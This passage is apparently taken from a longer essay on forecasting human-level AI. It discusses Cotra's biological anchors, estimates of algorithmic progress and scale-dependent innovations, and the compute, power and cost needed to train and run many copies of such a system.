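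Her "anchors" are comparisons with biology. The most extreme one counts all the computation that animals' brains have done during evolution, which is trillions of times more than any training run so far. Most of the debate was about another anchor, a model that does as much computation per second as a human brain.

The computation needed to train that model depends on how long it has to work on each task before it gets feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that it runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs a trillion practice tasks.

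| Length of one task | FLOP per task | FLOP for a trillion tasks | Cost at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁷ | $1 billion |
| One hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10³⁰ | $3.6 trillion |
| One year | 3 × 10²² | 3 × 10³⁴ | $30,000 trillion |

If training on one-second tasks is enough, developers can train the system by buying more of the existing hardware. If it takes hour-long tasks, they would need 18 times the computation of the largest training run likely by 2030, so they would have to wait for better chips, better algorithms or much larger budgets. If it takes year-long tasks, developers could not train the first system on present chips unless researchers found a far more efficient learning method.

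Cotra took a weighted average of her anchors. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls estimating about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median date was about 2050.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the risks of AI, rejected the method. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Yudkowsky distrusted comparisons with the brain and expected a change in AI methods that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Similarly, engineers learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, but a forecaster who had measured the energy use of birds would not have predicted the date.

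Yudkowsky thinks human-level AI could need very little computation. In a remark that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if people eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though that might take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes doubts the claim about the 286 because that chip can use only 16 megabytes of memory. If Yudkowsky is even roughly right, neither the first human-level system nor its widespread use needs better chips.

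Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI* defends the anchors as the best method available at the time. He also wrote that they were meant to set bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. This answers part of the objection, because an unknown algorithm that needs less compute than the brain would only make the date earlier. But the bound works only if developers have a way to turn that much compute into human-level ability. Otherwise, they could pass every anchor without achieving it, as LeCun would expect.

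### How the anchors have held up

When Alexander looked back in February 2026, nothing like the change Yudkowsky expected had happened. AI had improved fairly predictably as developers added effective compute. Alexander thought the anchors also matched how far AI still seemed to have to go, though he allowed that this might be luck. Nobody could directly check how much compute a human-level system needs, because nobody had built one.

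Cotra's date now looks too late, mainly because her growth rates were too low. She assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson in a later version of her report, but Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold growth. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at 30% a year but which turned out to be closer to 200%. With the corrected rates, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

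The choice of anchor mattered much less. When Alexander considered only a brain-sized model with tasks of hours to days, the forecast barely changed. At 10.7-fold annual growth, an anchor that is ten times too low makes the forecast only about a year too early. But once spending levels off, another tenfold increase takes six to nine years of chip progress. An error in estimating the brain's computation that hardly matters in 2026 could then determine whether developers have to wait for better hardware.

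Cotra has since moved to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and her timelines have become much shorter. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She was referring to a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. METR had reported that development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, but Anthropic redacted the most important data.

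### What current models use

Existing AI models allow an estimate that does not depend on the brain. People converse at 100 to 300 words per minute, according to *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025). To speak at 200 words per minute, a model must produce four or five tokens per second. The largest models of 2026 have about 10¹² parameters, by Wright and colleagues' count, and a model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Speaking at a human pace therefore takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about 1% of what an H100 can do. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token and need less computation.

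Reasoning models use more computation. If a model writes a hundred tokens of intermediate steps for every token in its answer, it needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the full capacity of one H100. It needs more chips for memory, since its 10¹² one-byte parameters fill 13 H100s.

The 2025 paper also finds that LLMs on ordinary GPUs process language about as efficiently as people, or more so. However, it includes any model that scores at least as well as "ChatGPT-2" (presumably GPT-2 from 2019), which is a low standard of quality.

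None of these models can yet do everything an employee does, so a human-level system may have to be larger. Barak guessed 10 to 100 trillion parameters. At a speaking pace and without long reasoning, such a model would need 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and its parameters would fill the memory of 125 to 1,250 H100s. The larger set of chips costs about $38 million, which wouldn't prevent a first system from being built. Training is harder because it would cost $1.2 trillion for the larger model.

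## Whether better algorithms can take the place of hardware

If researchers found algorithms that needed a hundredth of the compute, the $1.2 trillion bill for training Barak's larger model would fall to $12 billion, which several companies could pay without waiting for a better chip. Algorithms have probably improved more than a hundredfold since 2012. But developers were also moving to larger computers during that time, and some of the improvement may have depended on them.

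### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers often measure algorithmic efficiency in image recognition by how much training compute a method needs to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that by 2019, this took one forty-fourth as much compute as in 2012.

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold in total. The estimate covers only pre-training. The effect of better algorithms is also hard to separate from the effect of more compute, because later models had both. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could lower the 22,000-fold total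 by about a factor of ten.

A narrower measure gives a similar yearly rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's text-prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use test scores instead of prediction error. They combine the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model, and then fit a simple equation:

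capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size gives an estimate of k, which averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

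The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50, mostly because of uncertainty in k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold gain a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold gain. Extra compute seems to have improved the Llama 3.1 models less, so the method attributes more of the overall progress to algorithms.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain attributed to algorithms might come from better training data. Better data also saves compute without a new chip, so the distinction matters less for the hardware question. However, Cunningham and colleagues think developers may be able to gain only once from filtering bad text out of the pre-training data.

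### Catching up and going further

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, reports much higher rates. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after pre-training, and finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. At the 60-fold rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP one year would take less than 2 × 10²³ the next.

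Unlike the leader, developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, and they can train a small model on the answers of the leader's larger one (distillation). Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their estimate because their scores partly reflect compute used to train another model. The training data of later models may also include the test questions. Many later models reason at length before answering, which reduces the compute needed for training but increases the compute used for inference.

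A developer who wants to go beyond the best existing model has no better model to learn from. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year if training compute stayed fixed. The leading models have gained 0.55 points a year. GPT-5 is 1.05 points above GPT-4, so an advance of that size would take about three and a half years at fixed compute, instead of just under two.

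The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts GPT-4's effective training compute at 100,000 to a million times GPT-2's, after about four years. At threefold a year, better algorithms account for a factor of 81. The remaining factor of more than a thousand came from using more computation. If developers had kept training runs at GPT-2's size, algorithms improving at the same rate would have taken between ten and thirteen years to produce the same increase.

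Even that may be too optimistic, because all these calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one.

### Gundlach's experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with ablation experiments, in which they replaced individual parts of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older versions and measured how much more compute each variant needed to reach the same prediction error.

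| Innovation | What it changes | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | The formula that each unit applies to its inputs | 1.17-fold |
| Rotary encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44-fold |
| Earlier normalisation | Rescaling numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of SGD | The rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How fast the adjustments shrink during training | Less than 1.05-fold |

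The savings from separate improvements do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the type of network that most language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold saving in compute for the transformer, but the actual saving was only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Testing parts one by one can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

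They then included estimates from other papers for innovations that are hard to test in small models. These were a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold gain in the historical data is 290 times as large.

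To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate for each type. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly high prediction error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. A transformer with four parts reverted to older versions improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one. The innovations in the table therefore seem to help small and large runs about equally, while the switch to the transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its benefit grows with compute.

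The other scale-dependent innovation that Gundlach and colleagues identify is a correction to a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make the model larger. By their formula, a developer with a hundred times more compute should make the model 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow by the same factor, which is ten in this example. Their rule is known as Chinchilla, after their model. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute it saves, which gives a saving of 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46-fold at 10²⁵. These numbers assume that developers had followed Kaplan's advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

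Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The total falls short of the historical figure of 22,000 by an unexplained factor of 6.5.

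The largest transformer in these experiments took only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so the result for 2023 comes from extending the curves 65,000-fold, and small errors in their slopes have large effects. Changing the measured difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers by 25% in either direction puts the total gain at 2023 scale anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations make up most of the gain in either case. A more basic doubt is that better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and have rarely tried with LSTMs.

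The study also stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and the move to reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning alone was worth as much as ten times more pre-training compute, though it takes more compute to produce each answer.

### What happens when compute stays fixed

The published curves show how a scale-dependent gain works. Prediction error has a floor, because no model can guess every next word. Gundlach and colleagues put the floor at 1.9 in their units. With C for training compute in FLOP, the error above the floor is:

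LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer with 2017-style parts: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The transformer's error is 1.87 above the floor at 10¹⁸ FLOP. For the same error, the LSTM's equation gives 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 62 times as much compute. The table repeats the calculation for larger runs.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Error above the floor | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
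| 10¹⁸ | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280-fold |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300-fold |

The algorithm is the same in every row. A developer that switched to transformers in 2017 with 10¹⁸ FLOP would have had 62 times the algorithmic efficiency of LSTMs. If it later built up to 10²² FLOP, that figure would have risen to 1,300, a further 21-fold gain, even if its researchers discovered nothing new. A developer that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have got the 62-fold gain but not the further 21-fold one.

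Estimates that track progress by calendar year count this 21-fold gain as better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues show that this can be misleading, using a series of identical mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. These models seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but they show no improvement against ordinary transformers because they always need half as much compute.

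By the same analysis, a decade of new algorithms may have given a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP only about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would give a 32-fold gain over the same time. The usual view that algorithms improve much faster than chips may therefore hold only for developers with large and growing computing power.

### Whether researchers would find other methods

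Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large runs, but they question whether it had to. In an appendix, they compare two simple models. In these, A is the quality of the available algorithms, T is training compute, and C is now the resulting capability rather than compute. The conventional model is:

C = A × T

Their alternative is an extreme case of scale-dependent progress:

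C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms help only until A equals T. After that, the developer does not have enough compute to use them. With arbitrary units, the two models give:

| Compute T | Algorithms A | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 400 |

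Algorithms are a hundred times better in the third row than in the second. The conventional model predicts a hundredfold rise in capability, while the alternative predicts none, because capability cannot exceed T², or 100. In the last row, doubling compute raises that limit to 400. If the alternative model were right, research on algorithms could not make up for hardware that had stopped improving once capability had reached the limit.

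But developers may have found scale-dependent methods because their compute kept growing. A company that expects to have ten times more compute in two years has good reason to look for methods that will work well at that size, and little reason to make small runs as efficient as possible. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers short of compute would have the opposite incentives and could not even test methods meant for huge computers. If the supply of new chips stopped, companies might turn to methods for runs of a fixed size, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift "directed technical change".

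Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cannot rule this out, because they tested parts of today's large models, and a method that helps only small runs would never have been included in them. But the reply also lacks direct evidence, because nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve when a whole industry works with fixed compute. The Chinese companies that Dettmers mentions nearly matched the leading models with far fewer resources, but they were catching up.

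### Finding an algorithm and benefiting from it

Scale-dependent algorithms need large computers to produce their gains, but researchers may be able to find them on small ones. The transformer is an example. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculates that the experiments in the paper that introduced it took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's P100 chips from 2016. One Nvidia H100 chip running at full speed could repeat them in about eleven hours.

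Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated how many operations the original experiments took and how fast the researchers' hardware was. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation. They are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check their speed without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used hardware as fast as about fifty H100s.

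Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which cost around $240,000. Capping total operations at the number used to train GPT-2 gives about the same result. He concludes that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If so, researchers could keep finding new algorithms for a long time on existing chips.

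His figures describe successful, published experiments. They leave out failed attempts and later tests at full scale, and companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish all their methods. The computation required has also been rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a substantial amount. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and around a thousand H100s, which is far more than eight chips but still small compared with existing clusters.

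Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago study that comes closer to the opposite conclusion. In its review of past innovations, the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and researchers could not simply scale them up from small versions. The two results differ partly because Barnett counts every innovation equally, while the Chicago group focuses on the most important ones. They also differ on what counts as development. The transformer took little compute to develop if development ends with the first paper, but a lot if it includes the large runs that showed how much better transformers become with scale.

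Researchers need those large runs because a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues even consider methods that do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A researcher with eight chips would discard such methods. AI companies act as if experiments are very important. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

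### Whether more researchers could replace more experiments

If experiments need compute, a developer with a fixed number of chips could try to make up for the shortage with more research effort, such as planning experiments more carefully, stopping bad ones earlier and learning more from each result. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other.

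In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out whether researchers can take the place of experimental compute in AI research. They looked at how companies' use of each changed as the relative prices of the two changed. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models that companies eventually train.

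The answer depends heavily on whether small experiments remain informative about the newest models. Suppose a developer's chips can run a thousand useful experiments a month. If experiments of that size are still informative next year, the developer can still run a thousand a month, and better researchers will choose better ones. If each experiment has to be ten times as large to be informative, the same chips can run only a hundred a month. Researchers would then spend more of their time waiting for chips, and each additional hire would help less.

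Cunningham and colleagues' model gives a rough estimate between the two extremes. They assume that the number of researchers, the amount of experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year. In their model, research effort grows at an average of the growth rates of researchers and compute, weighted by companies' spending on each. They don't know the weights, but they cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds and stops growing while the number of researchers keeps tripling, research effort would grow about 1.44-fold a year (the cube root of three). Growth in algorithmic efficiency would eventually slow to the same rate.

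Even 1.44-fold a year requires a lot of extra effort. A company with 1,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would have 243,000 after five years. In practice, AI systems would have to do most of the additional research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI research by AI systems led to self-accelerating software progress, hardware constraints would no longer stop AI from becoming very powerful very quickly.

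### Freezing the chips

If chip production stopped completely, AI developers would have only the chips that already exist. A developer that used all 15 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide in January 2026 for a hundred days at 20% utilisation could do a training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly fifty times the size of Grok 4's. This is an upper limit, because it would leave no AI chips for anyone else during that time, and no data link could in practice join them all into one machine.

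Barak's larger model, at 10³⁰ FLOP, would take 38 times this limit. The hardest case in the example based on Cotra's anchors, with year-long practice tasks, would take more than a million times the limit. The table shows how long better algorithms would take to close each gap at three rates of progress. The lowest rate is based on the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to innovations that work equally well at any scale, spread over the six years from 2017 to 2023.

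| Yearly gain | Assumption | Years to a 38-fold gain | Years to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Progress continues at its historical rate | 3 | 13 |
| 1.44-fold | Experimental compute stops growing, but research staff does not | 10 | 38 |
| 1.17-fold | Only small improvements continue | 23 | 88 |

The top row is probably too optimistic if hardware is frozen, because its rate comes from years when compute was growing. The bottom row leaves out better data, reinforcement learning and any major new architecture, so it is probably too pessimistic. On this evidence, algorithms could plausibly replace a factor of ten or a hundred in hardware within a decade. Replacing a factor of a million within a few decades would take another breakthrough or two on the scale of the transformer.

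A steady rate of progress describes such breakthroughs poorly. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. A discovery whose benefit grows with scale is also most useful to developers who already have a lot of compute. If the curves for LSTMs and transformers stayed straight up to 10²⁶ FLOP, the transformer would need about 26,000 times less compute than the LSTM at that scale. A successor that improved on the transformer by as much would more than close the 38-fold gap at once, on the chips developers already own. No one knows whether such a successor exists, and extending the curves that far is little more than guesswork.

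This possibility fits LeCun's view better than the yearly rates do, since he expects progress from a few new ideas rather than from many small efficiency gains. The abilities he thinks AI lacks may not show up in measurements of efficiency. If an old method stops improving before it reaches the chosen level of performance, no amount of compute will make it match the new one, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the efficiency gain is then undefined. Past progress in predicting text with less compute is little evidence of whether someone will find a method that can plan.

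Stopping chip production is too harsh a test of LeCun's claim, however, because the claim allows for buying more of the same chips. The right test is to freeze chip designs while factories keep making chips. Training runs could then keep growing, and the benefits of scale-dependent algorithms would grow with them.

The power that Epoch AI considers possible across several sites by 2030 could be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, even with chips no more efficient than those of 2024. Barak's larger model would need five times as much compute. Better algorithms would make up the difference in a year and a half at the historical rate, or in ten years at the lowest rate in the table. If chip designs stopped improving, money and electricity would limit a first human-level system, and better algorithms would reduce the need for both.

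## What limits how many copies can run

When a developer finishes training a model, the computer that trained it becomes free to run it. The number of copies the computer can run depends on how much computation the training took and how much one copy needs.

Suppose a developer trains a human-level system with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as xAI used for Grok 4, in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds). Its cluster has to work at this speed:

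5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

If one copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers probably enough, the same cluster can run about 58,000 copies on the day training ends.

A single copy would need about 16,000 years to do as many operations as the training run did. To finish training in 100 days, the developer needs a cluster 58,000 times as fast as one copy, and that cluster can afterwards run 58,000 copies. A training run with more operations needs a bigger cluster to finish in the same 100 days, and a bigger cluster can run more copies.

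| Training compute (FLOP) | Needed per copy (FLOP/s) | Copies the training cluster can run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 5.8 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 58,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 580 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 10¹⁷ | 6 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ | Less than one |

The top row is close to what some developers expect. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model can run "millions" of copies of it.

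In the last two rows, a human-level system exists without being widespread, because training it takes little compute compared with running it. LeCun's distinction between building human-level AI and spreading it depends on such a case, and his figure of 100,000 to a million GPUs per copy belongs in the bottom row.

Developers can also move down the table by choice. The economic model *GATE* assumes that they can train an AI with less computation if they use between a hundred and a million times more each time the AI runs, depending on the task. Training an AI for longer than usual, by contrast, can reduce the computation needed to run it by only about a factor of ten. Ord points out that if a developer reaches a given level by using a hundred times more computation per task, its cluster can do only 1% as many tasks at once, so the 58,000 copies in the example become 580. He thinks the first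 human-level systems might then cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could study these systems and show them to governments, but few companies would have a reason to use them.

### Idle chips and shared memory

The figure of 58,000 copies is based on the chips being as busy when running the model as when training it. By Dan Fu's figures, chips are often less than half as busy in inference as in training, which would cut the number to 29,000 or less. The developer will probably also want to use some of its chips to train its next model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) assumes that companies use 40% of their compute for training in 2025 and 2026 and 20% by the end of 2027. Setting aside 40% would leave about 17,000 of the 29,000 copies.

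Memory could reduce the number much further. A model with 10¹² parameters fills the memory of 13 H100s, but generating text at the pace of human speech takes only about 1% of one H100's computing capacity. A single copy would therefore occupy 13 chips and leave their processors almost idle.

Companies avoid this by batching, which means serving many users each time the chips read the parameters. Batching also saves a lot of energy, because fetching a number from memory can take far more than calculating with it. In 2016, one access to memory outside the chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while one 16-bit multiplication took 1.1, according to figures in Hennessy's talk *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026). The memory in today's AI chips is more efficient, but the difference is still large.

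Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, describes the effect with a simple formula:

energy per token = m + k ÷ b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for loading the parameters, and m is the energy for each request's own calculations. A request processed alone accounts for all of k, but in a batch of a hundred, each request accounts for only a hundredth of it.

The same 13 H100s can do 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, enough arithmetic for 1,300 copies talking at a human pace. At 1,000 watts per chip, one copy running alone uses 13 kilowatts, while 1,300 copies use 10 watts each, less than a brain. Real systems run fewer copies because each conversation needs its own memory and larger batches make each user wait longer for the next word.

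Batching works because all the copies use the same parameters. But human-level copies may have to learn different things on the job, as people do. If each copy changed its own parameters as it learned, the chips would have to load a separate set for each one, and the cost per copy would rise towards that of running a single copy alone. Developers could avoid this by storing what a copy learns as text or in a small add-on to the shared model. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for a human-level worker.

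Dettmers concludes that large models are cheap to run only for companies with many users to share the cost, so a free model that anyone can download spreads less than one might expect. He thinks better software could let small operators run a model with about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run theirs. More organisations could then afford their own copies without any change in the chips.

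### Power for eight billion people

A copy that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s fully occupies one H100 and draws about a kilowatt. The table compares it with a copy as efficient as a brain, assuming each of eight billion people has a copy running all the time. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts.

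| | 1 kilowatt per copy | 25 watts per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Power for 8 billion copies | 8 TW | 0.2 TW |
| Compared with world electricity generation | 2.3 times | 6% |
| Compared with data centres' use in 2025 | 145 times | 3.6 times |

Universal use is out of reach if each copy draws a kilowatt. At 25 watts per copy, it would require a large but conceivable expansion of data centres. Chips would have to become 40 times as efficient to make that reduction, which would take 11 years at the 40% annual improvement Epoch AI measured up to 2024, or 19 years at the 21% a year Nvidia achieved between its Hopper and Blackwell generations.

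Buying the chips would be as hard as powering them. Eight billion H100s at $30,000 each would cost $240 trillion, about two years of the world's economic output. For a single copy, the chip costs $10,000 a year over three years, while the electricity costs about $900 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A company deciding whether to use a copy will therefore care mostly about price-performance. Energy efficiency becomes decisive when there isn't enough electricity to run all the chips people can afford.

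But few people need an assistant that works day and night. If each of the eight billion used a copy for an hour a day, about 333 million would be running at any moment. They would draw 333 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of the world's electricity and six times what data centres used in 2025. The copies could also run wherever power is available, since, as Ord notes, companies can spread inference over many locations far more easily than training.

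Copies that do paid work could become common well before everyone has a personal one. At the prices above, a copy costs $1.24 an hour if its chip is fully used, and about $12 an hour at 10% utilisation. Both are far below the $100 an hour that AI Impacts allows for human labour. These costs assume that a copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it needs a hundred times as much, it costs $124 an hour even on fully used chips, and only the most valuable work would justify that cost.

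### What the existing chips already serve

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user received an hour of output a week at a speaking pace, about seven million conversations would be running at any moment. A model that needs 10¹³ FLOP/s per conversation would then require around 71,000 H100s at full speed, or 710,000 at 10% utilisation. The larger figure is about 5% of the world's supply, which was more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The hour a week is only an assumption, but the estimate suggests that existing chips can support a very widely used AI system.

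A human-level system that reasons at length could need a hundred times as much computation for the same conversation. Giving the same users an hour a week would then take 71 million H100-equivalents at 10% utilisation, nearly five times the stock of January 2026. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach that size within two years, although most of the chips will be used for other work.

In October 2026, Epoch AI similarly forecast that the chips and data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the US has workers. The forecast's title refers to hundreds of millions of agents. Current agents cannot do everything a worker does, so the forecast is about how many agents could run, not how many workers they would replace.

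The growth in supply comes mostly from making more chips, and partly from making better ones. How long it can continue depends on chip factories, memory, grid connections and money. Memory is a particular concern because it improves more slowly than arithmetic. Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford University, expects chip technology to fall further behind its old pace, "particularly for memory technologies". He also warned that the power and cost of inference could overtake those of training by 2026. Developers would then have to choose between serving more users and training the next model.

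### Why running a model gets cheaper

If better chips determined how far AI spreads, they should account for most of the fall in the price of using it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) separated the causes of that fall. They calculated each model's cost on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models with the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year.

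To separate the effect of competition, they compared prices for all models with prices for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company can offer an open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the cost of running it. Prices for all models fell faster, and they attributed the difference to shrinking profit margins. They took the contribution of hardware from Rahman's estimate of chip prices and counted the rest of the price decline as algorithmic progress, which includes better training data and distillation.

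| | Graduate-level science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price per year | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| From competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| From cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| From better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Hardware's share, on a logarithmic scale | 21% | 15% |

Even the hardware share is probably a little too high. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year, which makes chips 1.43 times as cost-effective each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the same analysis but puts the improvement at about 1.3 times, which would make hardware's share 11% to 16%.

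On this evidence, LeCun's remark overstates hardware's role in the spread of AI. Better algorithms have done more than better chips to make a given ability affordable. Suppose the first human-level system costs $1,000 an hour to run, and mass use requires $40. If the price falls fivefold each year, it will reach $40 in two years, compared with nine years if only better hardware lowers it, at 1.43-fold a year.

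The measured rates of price decline are uncertain. For the science questions, the 90% confidence interval for the total runs from 2.4- to 11.5-fold. A third benchmark, made up of real software problems, had only 13 data points, too few to rule out that the price hadn't fallen at all. On the science questions, prices also fell much faster for the highest scores (31-fold a year) than for the lowest (1.7-fold a year).

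The cost of the best available performance rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even as older abilities became cheaper, because new models are larger and reason for longer. If the cost of running a model falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, using the best model costs ten times as much as before. The first human-level system would probably be one of these expensive models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord's worry about high running costs by arguing that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast.

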